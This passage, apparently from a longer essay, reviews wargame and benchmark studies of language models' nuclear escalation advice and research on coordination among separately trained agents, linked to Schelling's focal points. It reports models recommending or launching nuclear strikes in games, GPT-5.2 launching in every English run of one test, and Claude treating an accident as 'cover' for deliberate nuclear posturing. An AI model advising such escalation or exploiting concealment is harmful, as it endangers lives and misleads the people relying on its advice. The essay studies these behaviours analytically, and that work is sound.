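In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute Payne's results to the models' training text. They argue, in a passage that League and Dawson quote, that models were trained on a great deal of writing about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about de-escalation. Payne also mentions the Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

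In a set of Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way might also repeat the nuclear strategy in its training data. It is less clear why such a model would not also repeat the restraint that governments have actually shown since 1945.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested how language influences models' advice. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta and win Alpha the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation, and the instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Touchent ran each version 30 times. The table gives the percentage of runs with a launch for three of the models.

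| | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6, in English** | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, in English** | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Japanese** | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.2, in English** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a further test of the case where Alpha was already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese, although the goal, options and payoffs were the same. Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. That is plausible, but nobody outside the developers can inspect the training text to check it. Language made little difference to five of the nine models, which launched in most runs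 in any language.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a large test of models' advice, gives some evidence about menus. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 responses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, developed the benchmark with the data company Scale AI. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

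Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Listing nuclear use as an option is evidently not enough to make models choose it often. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all the subjects tested, most of the alternatives models proposed were close to an option already listed.

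All three studies included GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, reached the tactical threshold in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, and launched in every English run of Touchent's. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate and the benchmark gives it one. Still, the model's training text was presumably the same each time, so it can't explain such large differences by itself. The benchmark had no opponent to beat and no score, so the low rate there fits League and Dawson's view that objectives matter. But the benchmark's scenarios were also different, and may have given models less reason to use nuclear weapons.

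Models may also escalate because they are playing a role. The benchmark placed different countries in the same situations, and models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea but 10 per cent when advising the United States. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy, so the differences between countries may reflect real policies as well as stereotypes. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its unpredictability was a tool.

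Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This shows that the models differed, but both roles came from the same Cold War drama and could have pushed all the models towards confrontation. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model may treat a launch as a legitimate move in a game but respond differently to a request for real advice.

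League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate two of these explanations. It would keep the model version and scenario fixed, and vary whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose moves from a menu or write their own. If goals cause the escalation, it should appear whenever the players have a goal, and if menus cause it, whenever they have a menu. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. An experimenter could also test the effect of training text by adding versions in other languages, or the effect of role-play by removing the leaders' personalities.

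Results from only a few runs could easily be misleading. When Jensen and colleagues asked models each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced the results, also cautions that the benchmark can't determine why models differ.

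### Comparisons with human players

Human players might also use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards them for it, so the models' choices need to be compared with people's. But Payne ran no games with people, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is older but offers the closest direct comparison between people and models. It put 107 national security experts through a fictional US-China crisis and had language models simulate teams in the same crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices. But the game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether people would have stopped at a threshold that models cross.

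*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited. Nuclear use appeared most likely when the stakes were critical but did not threaten a state's existence. The author reached a similar conclusion from tabletop exercises and political-military analysis. These findings are some evidence that models and people escalate in similar circumstances, but they don't show whether both do so equally often.

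### Whether the models reasoned as Schelling expected

In one of Payne's games, mutual expectations seem to have held a limit in place, as Schelling described. GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in a scenario where allies were watching for signs of weakness. For 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signals, even though one was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

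But GPT-5.2 showed much the same restraint whether or not its opponents did. Payne found that the unrestrained opponents escalated because they trusted GPT-5.2 not to respond aggressively. Kilgour and Zagare's model of limited war would predict this escalation, since the opponents did not expect GPT-5.2 to cross the limit in reply.

Models used nuclear weapons when they trusted the other side's restraint, but at other times they did so because they expected the enemy to escalate anyway. Shortly before one deadline, GPT-5.2 justified several tactical strikes partly by saying that its opponent would probably expand its own nuclear attacks.

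The models also seem to have lacked the fear that Schelling relied on, that once the first line was crossed there would be no other place to stop. After one nuclear exchange had begun, Gemini wrote that this "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". Claude described a limited strike as a way of resisting defeat that kept "the door open for de-escalation". They were mostly right about the game, since all-out war remained rare. Because they could still stop before all-out war, they had less reason to respect the first line.

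Accidents gave the models a chance to protect a limit after a breach, as the Allied commander had done at Anzio. A model could have explained publicly that it had not meant to escalate. On one occasion, Claude instead noted that its opponent didn't know about the accident, and that this might provide "cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing.

The scoring gave the models little cause to reason as Schelling thought governments would. For example, on the last turn of a game with a deadline, there was no future restraint left to protect. A fairer test of Schelling's account would remove the territorial reward for first use and make later turns much worse for both sides once either had crossed the threshold. If models then observed the threshold against opponents who would retaliate, but crossed it against opponents who would not, they would be treating it as Schelling thought governments do.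 If they crossed it as often as before, the scoring would be a poor explanation for their behaviour in the original games.

In Touchent's game the enemy could not reply and there were no later rounds, which removed every reason Schelling gave for restraint. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, although it had never deliberately chosen all-out war in Payne's games, where the enemy could strike back. Its restraint in Payne's games therefore looks more like deterrence than a taboo. Claude Opus never launched in English unless Alpha was losing. In one run in Japanese where Alpha was losing, it held back and wrote, in Touchent's translation, that a nation choosing genocide to win "is not qualified for victory".

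## Whether agents without a shared culture can have focal points

GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini all learned from human writing, so even when they disagree about what is obvious, they share words such as "border" and "nuclear weapon". Other agents may have much less in common, for example if one learned by playing against itself in a simulator and another learned from years of sensor readings at sea.

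The main argument that agents without a shared culture cannot have focal points concerns options that differ only in what the players call them. Swapping the names of two such options doesn't change the game, so a rule that prefers one of them has to mention its name. Agents that use different names can't both follow that rule.

### Options that differ only in name

Suppose two space probes have lost contact and must choose the same one of four landing sites. Three of the sites are alike in every way the probes can detect, including their positions relative to one another. Meeting at any of these three is worth 10 to each probe. The fourth site is colder, and meeting there is worth 9 to each. Probes that land at different sites get nothing.

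Each probe lists the sites in its own order. If the two orders are unrelated, probes that follow the rule "land at the first warm site on your list" will meet only one time in three and earn 3.33 on average. No other rule for choosing among the warm sites does better, because whatever is true of one is true of the other two. But both probes can identify the cold site, so if they follow the rule "land at the cold site", they will always meet and get 9. This rule would still be better if the cold site were worth only 4, because 4 is more than a third of the value of a warm site.

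So the argument about names is correct for the three warm sites but not for the fourth. *Rationalizing Focal Points* (2001) builds a theory on similar reasoning. It combines a form of team reasoning with the principle of insufficient reason, under which a player with no grounds for telling options apart treats them as equally likely.

Aharon and colleagues give a general version in an appendix. They sort the equilibria of a game into classes, called orbits, whose members are equally salient. If exactly one class has a single member, that member is the focal point. In *The Role of Representation in Interaction*, Kraus and Rosenschein (1991) imagine two game-show contestants who each divide 100 one-dollar bills between pile A and pile B. Each wins a car if their divisions match. Swapping the names of the piles turns 40–60 into 60–40, so 100 of the 101 possible divisions fall into pairs. Only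 50–50 stays the same, so it is the focal point. If several classes in a game have a single member, the players must also agree on which class stands out most.

Schelling's heads-or-tails game has no option that treats the players equally, as a 50–50 split does. If the players change places and heads is swapped with tails, the payoffs stay the same, so the game's structure doesn't distinguish matching on heads from matching on tails. A third option that paid both players equally would stand out, because the swap would not change it. When the players' positions are symmetric, structure alone can only single out an outcome that treats them equally. Real enemies are seldom in symmetric positions, and a difference between them may single out an outcome that favours one side.

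### Agents that train apart

Machine learning researchers study a practical version of this problem called zero-shot coordination, in which agents that trained separately must work together the first time they meet. In the usual training method, self-play, a program plays every role in a game and improves at all of them. This works well for chess and poker, but in cooperative games it tends to produce private conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each pair that trains together learns to swerve left or to swerve right, so robots from different pairs crash half the time.

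Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a method that avoids such conventions. In their simplest test, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, which are worth more. Two such agents that trained separately match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Agents trained by other-play pull the tenth lever and always score 0.9.

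Self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. During training, each agent sees the game under its own randomly chosen relabelling. A convention that depends on the names of the levers fails under most relabellings, so the agent learns to avoid it.

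Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. They trained 12 agents by self-play, varying only the design of the network and the random starting point. Out of a maximum of 25 points, the agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

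The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so other-play shuffled them during training. This raised the average score of separately trained agents playing together to 15.32. When the agents also practised predicting which of their cards they could play, the average reached 22.07. But shuffling the colours doesn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is arbitrary even though it treats all the colours alike.

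The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, neither of which had learned from human games. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an agent can become easier for people to work with just by avoiding conventions that a stranger couldn't guess.

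Level-by-level reasoning did not help separately trained agents coordinate. Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents to reason up to five levels deep, and separately trained agents never averaged more than 2.5 points together. A team reasoner would choose the 0.9 lever, as agents trained with other-play do.

Later researchers have looked for other differences that agents could use. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) deals with signals whose meaning is normally arbitrary, such as a light that could mean "cat" or "dog". If some messages are more frequent than others and some signals take more energy to send, the possible codes are no longer equivalent. Suppose four animals in five are cats and switching on the light uses energy. Each agent can work out alone that leaving the light off for cats uses less energy than leaving it off for dogs.

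Other-play also needs somebody to tell the agents which relabellings leave the game unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes agents that learn this from playing. These agents treat two actions as interchangeable if swapping them preserves the expected score, even if the swap changes the game in other respects. Agents that used this looser standard coordinated significantly better with strangers. But the method depends heavily on which strategies the agents learn from, so two agents with different experience might disagree about which options are interchangeable.

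### Making a precedent

Agents that meet more than once can use what happened last time to coordinate. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players with identical preferences who repeatedly face the same coordination problem and are unsure how their partners will respond to it. In some of their examples, the players use precedents as focal points.

Suppose the two probes must meet many times, and each can see where the other landed. If they both try the warm sites, they have a one in three chance of meeting the first time. If they meet, that site now differs from the other two, so they can both return to it. If they miss, one warm site remains unused, so they can both go there next. Either way, they are sure of meeting from the second landing onwards. This earns 3.33 on average from the first landing and 10 from each one after that, compared with 9 every time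 at the cold site. The warm sites are better if there will be at least seven landings.

With only two options, past play can be an ambiguous guide to what to choose next. Treutlein and colleagues describe a two-round game in which two players each pull one of two levers, gaining a point if they match and losing one if they don't. In the first round, they can only choose at random. If they match, they could both repeat their choice in the second round or both switch to the other lever. Either plan earns half a point on average over the two rounds, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose half a point on average. Agents trained with other-play may learn to repeat in one training run and to switch in another, because the method rates both plans equally.

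Treutlein and colleagues used this example to correct the claim that other-play is the best possible method. They define a label-free coordination problem, in which each designer gets a copy of the same game with the names scrambled and all the designers use the same learning algorithm. They prove that other-play becomes optimal if the designers add a tie-breaker. Their tie-breaker is a neural network with fixed random settings that assigns a number to every possible course of play. Each designer trains several agents and keeps the one with the highest average number.

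They do not regard this as a real solution, because the random network is another convention that the designers must share in advance. They would rather have designers share only general ideas, and no code, settings or random seeds, though they admit that the difference between an idea and a detail is vague. A general preference for simple plans might count as an idea, and it could lead both players to repeat.

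The same objection applies to rational learning in general. Goyal and Janssen, who examined Haller and Crawford's theory among others, argue that proofs of successful learning rely on assumptions that already contain a convention. Repeating what worked seems sensible to people, but the payoffs in the two-lever game give players just as much reason to switch.

In a mixed-motive game, the players would also have reasons to disagree about which plan to follow. If the first match happened to favour A, A would want to repeat it, while B would want to take turns. Each could present its preference as the natural lesson of that match.

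People can learn in the way the theory recommends, but not reliably. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the mental effort the task required and the information players had. Irrelevant information and complicated tasks could both hinder this learning, and players did not always use the optimal strategy even when only one strategy was optimal. Wars are complicated and full of irrelevant information, and a failed first attempt does far more harm than a missed landing.

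Larger groups can also form precedents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game in random pairs. Both models gained points if they chose the same name from a list and lost points otherwise. Each model could see only its own recent games, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when individual models had shown no preference for them at the start. A small group of models that always chose a different name could sometimes overturn an established convention.

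The experiment shows that a convention can spread without any agent seeing the whole group. It doesn't show what agents without any common background would do, because these models had learned from human text. A precedent also helps only those who know about it. Two populations that developed separately could settle on different names, leaving their agents without a shared precedent when they met.

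### Rules about structure

Kraus and Rosenschein wanted machines to find focal points the first time they meet. Their example is a team of robots on Mars that lose radio contact and need to meet again. The robots can't arrange a meeting place beforehand, because nobody knows what the terrain will look like. But they could look for a place that stands out, such as the only one of its kind, the largest, or the middle of a symmetrical arrangement.

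*Exploiting Focal Points Among Alternative Solutions* (Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster, 2000) describes two approaches to using focal points to coordinate artificial agents. One uses decision theory, which makes it easier to take the value of each option into account. The other uses step logic, which tracks how long an agent has been reasoning, so it can represent that some options are harder to find than others. In simulations with randomly generated problems, focal points were an effective way to coordinate.

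A later paper adapts the rules into a simple scoring algorithm. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2007), in *Using Focal Point Learning to Improve Tactic Coordination in Human-Machine Interactions*, use four rules: centrality, extremeness, firstness (coming first in a list or being closest) and singularity (being unlike the rest). The agent gives each option c a value v(r, c) under each rule r, and then takes the average over the set of rules R:

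FV(c) = Σᵣ v(r, c) / |R|

It chooses the option with the highest average. The gap between the two highest averages indicates how easy the problem is.

Two agents with the same four rules can choose differently if they weight the rules differently. Suppose five shapes stand in a row, all circles except a triangle in the middle. An agent scores each shape from 0 to 1 on singularity (1 divided by the number of shapes of that kind), centrality, extremeness and firstness, then chooses the shape with the highest average. The triangle gets 1 for singularity, 1 for centrality and 0 for the other two, an average of 0.5. The first circle gets 0.25 for singularity, 0 for centrality, 1 for extremeness and 1 for firstness, an average of about 0.56, so the agent chooses the circle. If firstness counts for only half as much, the circle's average falls to about 0.44 and the agent chooses the triangle.

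Kraus and her colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind on two robots that needed to agree on one object from a small set, and the robots nearly always succeeded. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein say in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (2010) that this is not very surprising, because both robots ran the same algorithm. Matching people's choices was harder. In their own experiments, an agent that learned from human choices how much each rule mattered predicted those choices 35 per cent more accurately than one that used the rules without learning.

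### Unique under which description?

Kraus and Rosenschein argue that a focal point has to be easy to find as well as unique, because every option is unique in some respect. For example, a contestant could divide the bills 16–84 because Americans elected presidents in 1916 and 1984, and the names Wilson and Reagan have the same number of letters. No other pair of twentieth-century years whose last two digits add up to 100 has this property. They add that few people would expect a partner to think of the presidents.

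That is a good reply for people, but how easily an agent finds a description depends on the concepts it already has. For example, a limit of 100 stands out as a round number to people who count in tens, but an agent that counted in eights would find 64 rounder. The equal division of the bills avoids this problem because two piles are equal however anyone counts them.

The rules for finding focal points have the same weakness. Zuckerman and colleagues had to decide by hand what each rule meant in each game. Extremeness meant the ends of the row in a game with shapes, but the oldest or youngest candidate in a game about an election. They saw no use for it in a game about piles of money on a board. Each decision was sensible, but a designer with a different background could have made different ones. In Michael Bacharach's theory of frames, players can use only the descriptions that occur to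 them, and this limit applies to the designers as much as to the agents.

One mathematical definition of simplicity seems to avoid this difficulty only for very long descriptions. It measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every object. That amount hardly matters when descriptions are very long, but "no gas" and "no gas except in defence" both have short descriptions, and the fixed amount could easily exceed the difference in their lengths. An agent whose language had a short word for "gas except in defence" might find that rule just as simple to state as "no gas".

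Even the example of the four landing sites assumes that both probes divide the ground into the same four sites. If one probe treated two of the warm sites as a single plain, the third warm site would stand out to it, and it might land there while the other probe landed at the cold site. Agents can use structure in place of shared names only if they already share some way of dividing up the world.

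### Whether different learners form the same concepts

Agents might come to share concepts because they all learn about the same world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries of it more useful than others, and that many kinds of mind would learn to use them.

Some evidence suggests that models trained on different kinds of data come to see similar likenesses between things. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on images with models trained on text, checking whether they treated the same items as most alike. Better language models agreed more closely with the image models, but the agreement was still only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong. They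 also noted that people build all these models with similar aims and equipment, which could explain some of the similarity.

A better test would use an agent that had never seen human data. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues could read many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found other concepts that did not appear in human games, and they taught some of them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

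The concepts that people and AlphaZero share are mostly ones that help win at chess. By the same reasoning, agents fighting over territory would probably all learn to represent supplies, losses and ground that is hard to cross. It is less clear that they would all distinguish poison gas from explosives, since an agent could plan battles well enough by treating both as ways of disabling troops.

Agents with the same concepts may also have different conventions. The Hanabi agents all learned the same game by the same method, and presumably all learned to tell the colours apart and recognise a playable card, but they still coordinated badly with one another.

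### Players from different countries

Human groups always share some culture, but comparing them gives some idea of how much partial cultural differences matter. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-Dependent Strategies in Coordination Games*, ran an online experiment with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. The game had three equilibria. Two of them gave very unequal payoffs, each favouring a different player. The third gave both players the same amount, but a slightly lower total.

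A rule based only on structure would choose the equal outcome, because swapping the players turns each unequal outcome into the other and leaves the equal one unchanged. Americans chose it more often than Indians did, and Indians responded more strongly when the experimenters prompted players towards the strategies that led to unequal payoffs. People predicted the choices of their own group more accurately. They coordinated significantly more often, and earned more, when their partner came from the same group.

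These players all understood the same instructions and could see which outcome was equal, so the groups differed in what they expected of their partners, not in what they could recognise. Agents with no common culture might have the same trouble. Even if each could find the option that stands out structurally, each would also need a reason to think the other was looking for structure.

An announcement could give agents without a shared culture a focal point. Kraus and Rosenschein imagine a contestant shouting "60–40!" on the way to the isolation booth, which makes that the only division anyone has announced. One side can choose a surrogate goal by itself in this way. But an announcement helps only if the listener understands it, and agents without a common culture may not have a common language either.

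### Which of Schelling's limits would survive

"None at all" has the best chance of being a focal point for agents without a shared culture, because zero is the same in any unit. A limit of 850 gas shells a month is also a limit of about 28 a day, or of some number of kilograms a year. Changing the unit can turn any positive number into any other, so no positive number stands out. "No limits at all" is also the same in any unit, but agents that both preferred a restrained war would still have a reason to choose zero, since they could compare the payoffs of the two options.

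However, a limit of "none" works only if the agents agree on what it rules out. Two agents that had both decided to use no gas could still disagree about whether tear gas, smoke or burning fuel counted. If one classified weapons by their chemistry and the other by how many people they killed, each could follow its own rule and still appear to the other to be breaking it.

A river is easier to recognise, at least for agents that have to move things across the ground. It slows troops down and makes them harder to supply, so any agent that planned well would take it into account. Agents that fought with aircraft or through computer networks would have much less reason to notice it. To be a focal point, the river would also have to be the only one on the map, or much larger than the rest. A coastline is more reliable, because the difference between land and sea affects almost everything that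 happens on the surface. The strait beside Formosa would probably stand out even to agents that knew nothing of the governments on either side.

The legal status of a border would mean nothing to such agents. The 38th parallel depends on the custom of dividing a circle into 360 degrees, and an agent that divided it into 400 would have no line there. It could still identify the equator, because the Earth's rotation determines its position. But people's behaviour makes many borders visible. An agent that had never read a treaty could still observe that patrols turn back at a certain line, that roads have barriers there, and that prices differ on either side. It would then be learning a precedent set by people. Two such agents could use the line as a focal point if each had reason to think the other had observed it too.

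Nuclear weapons fall somewhere between the river and the border. An agent that classified weapons by explosion size would agree with Schelling that only convention sets small nuclear weapons apart. An agent that classified them by how they release energy would be just as accurate, but it would find a sharp division, since nuclear reactions leave radioactive traces that chemical explosives do not.
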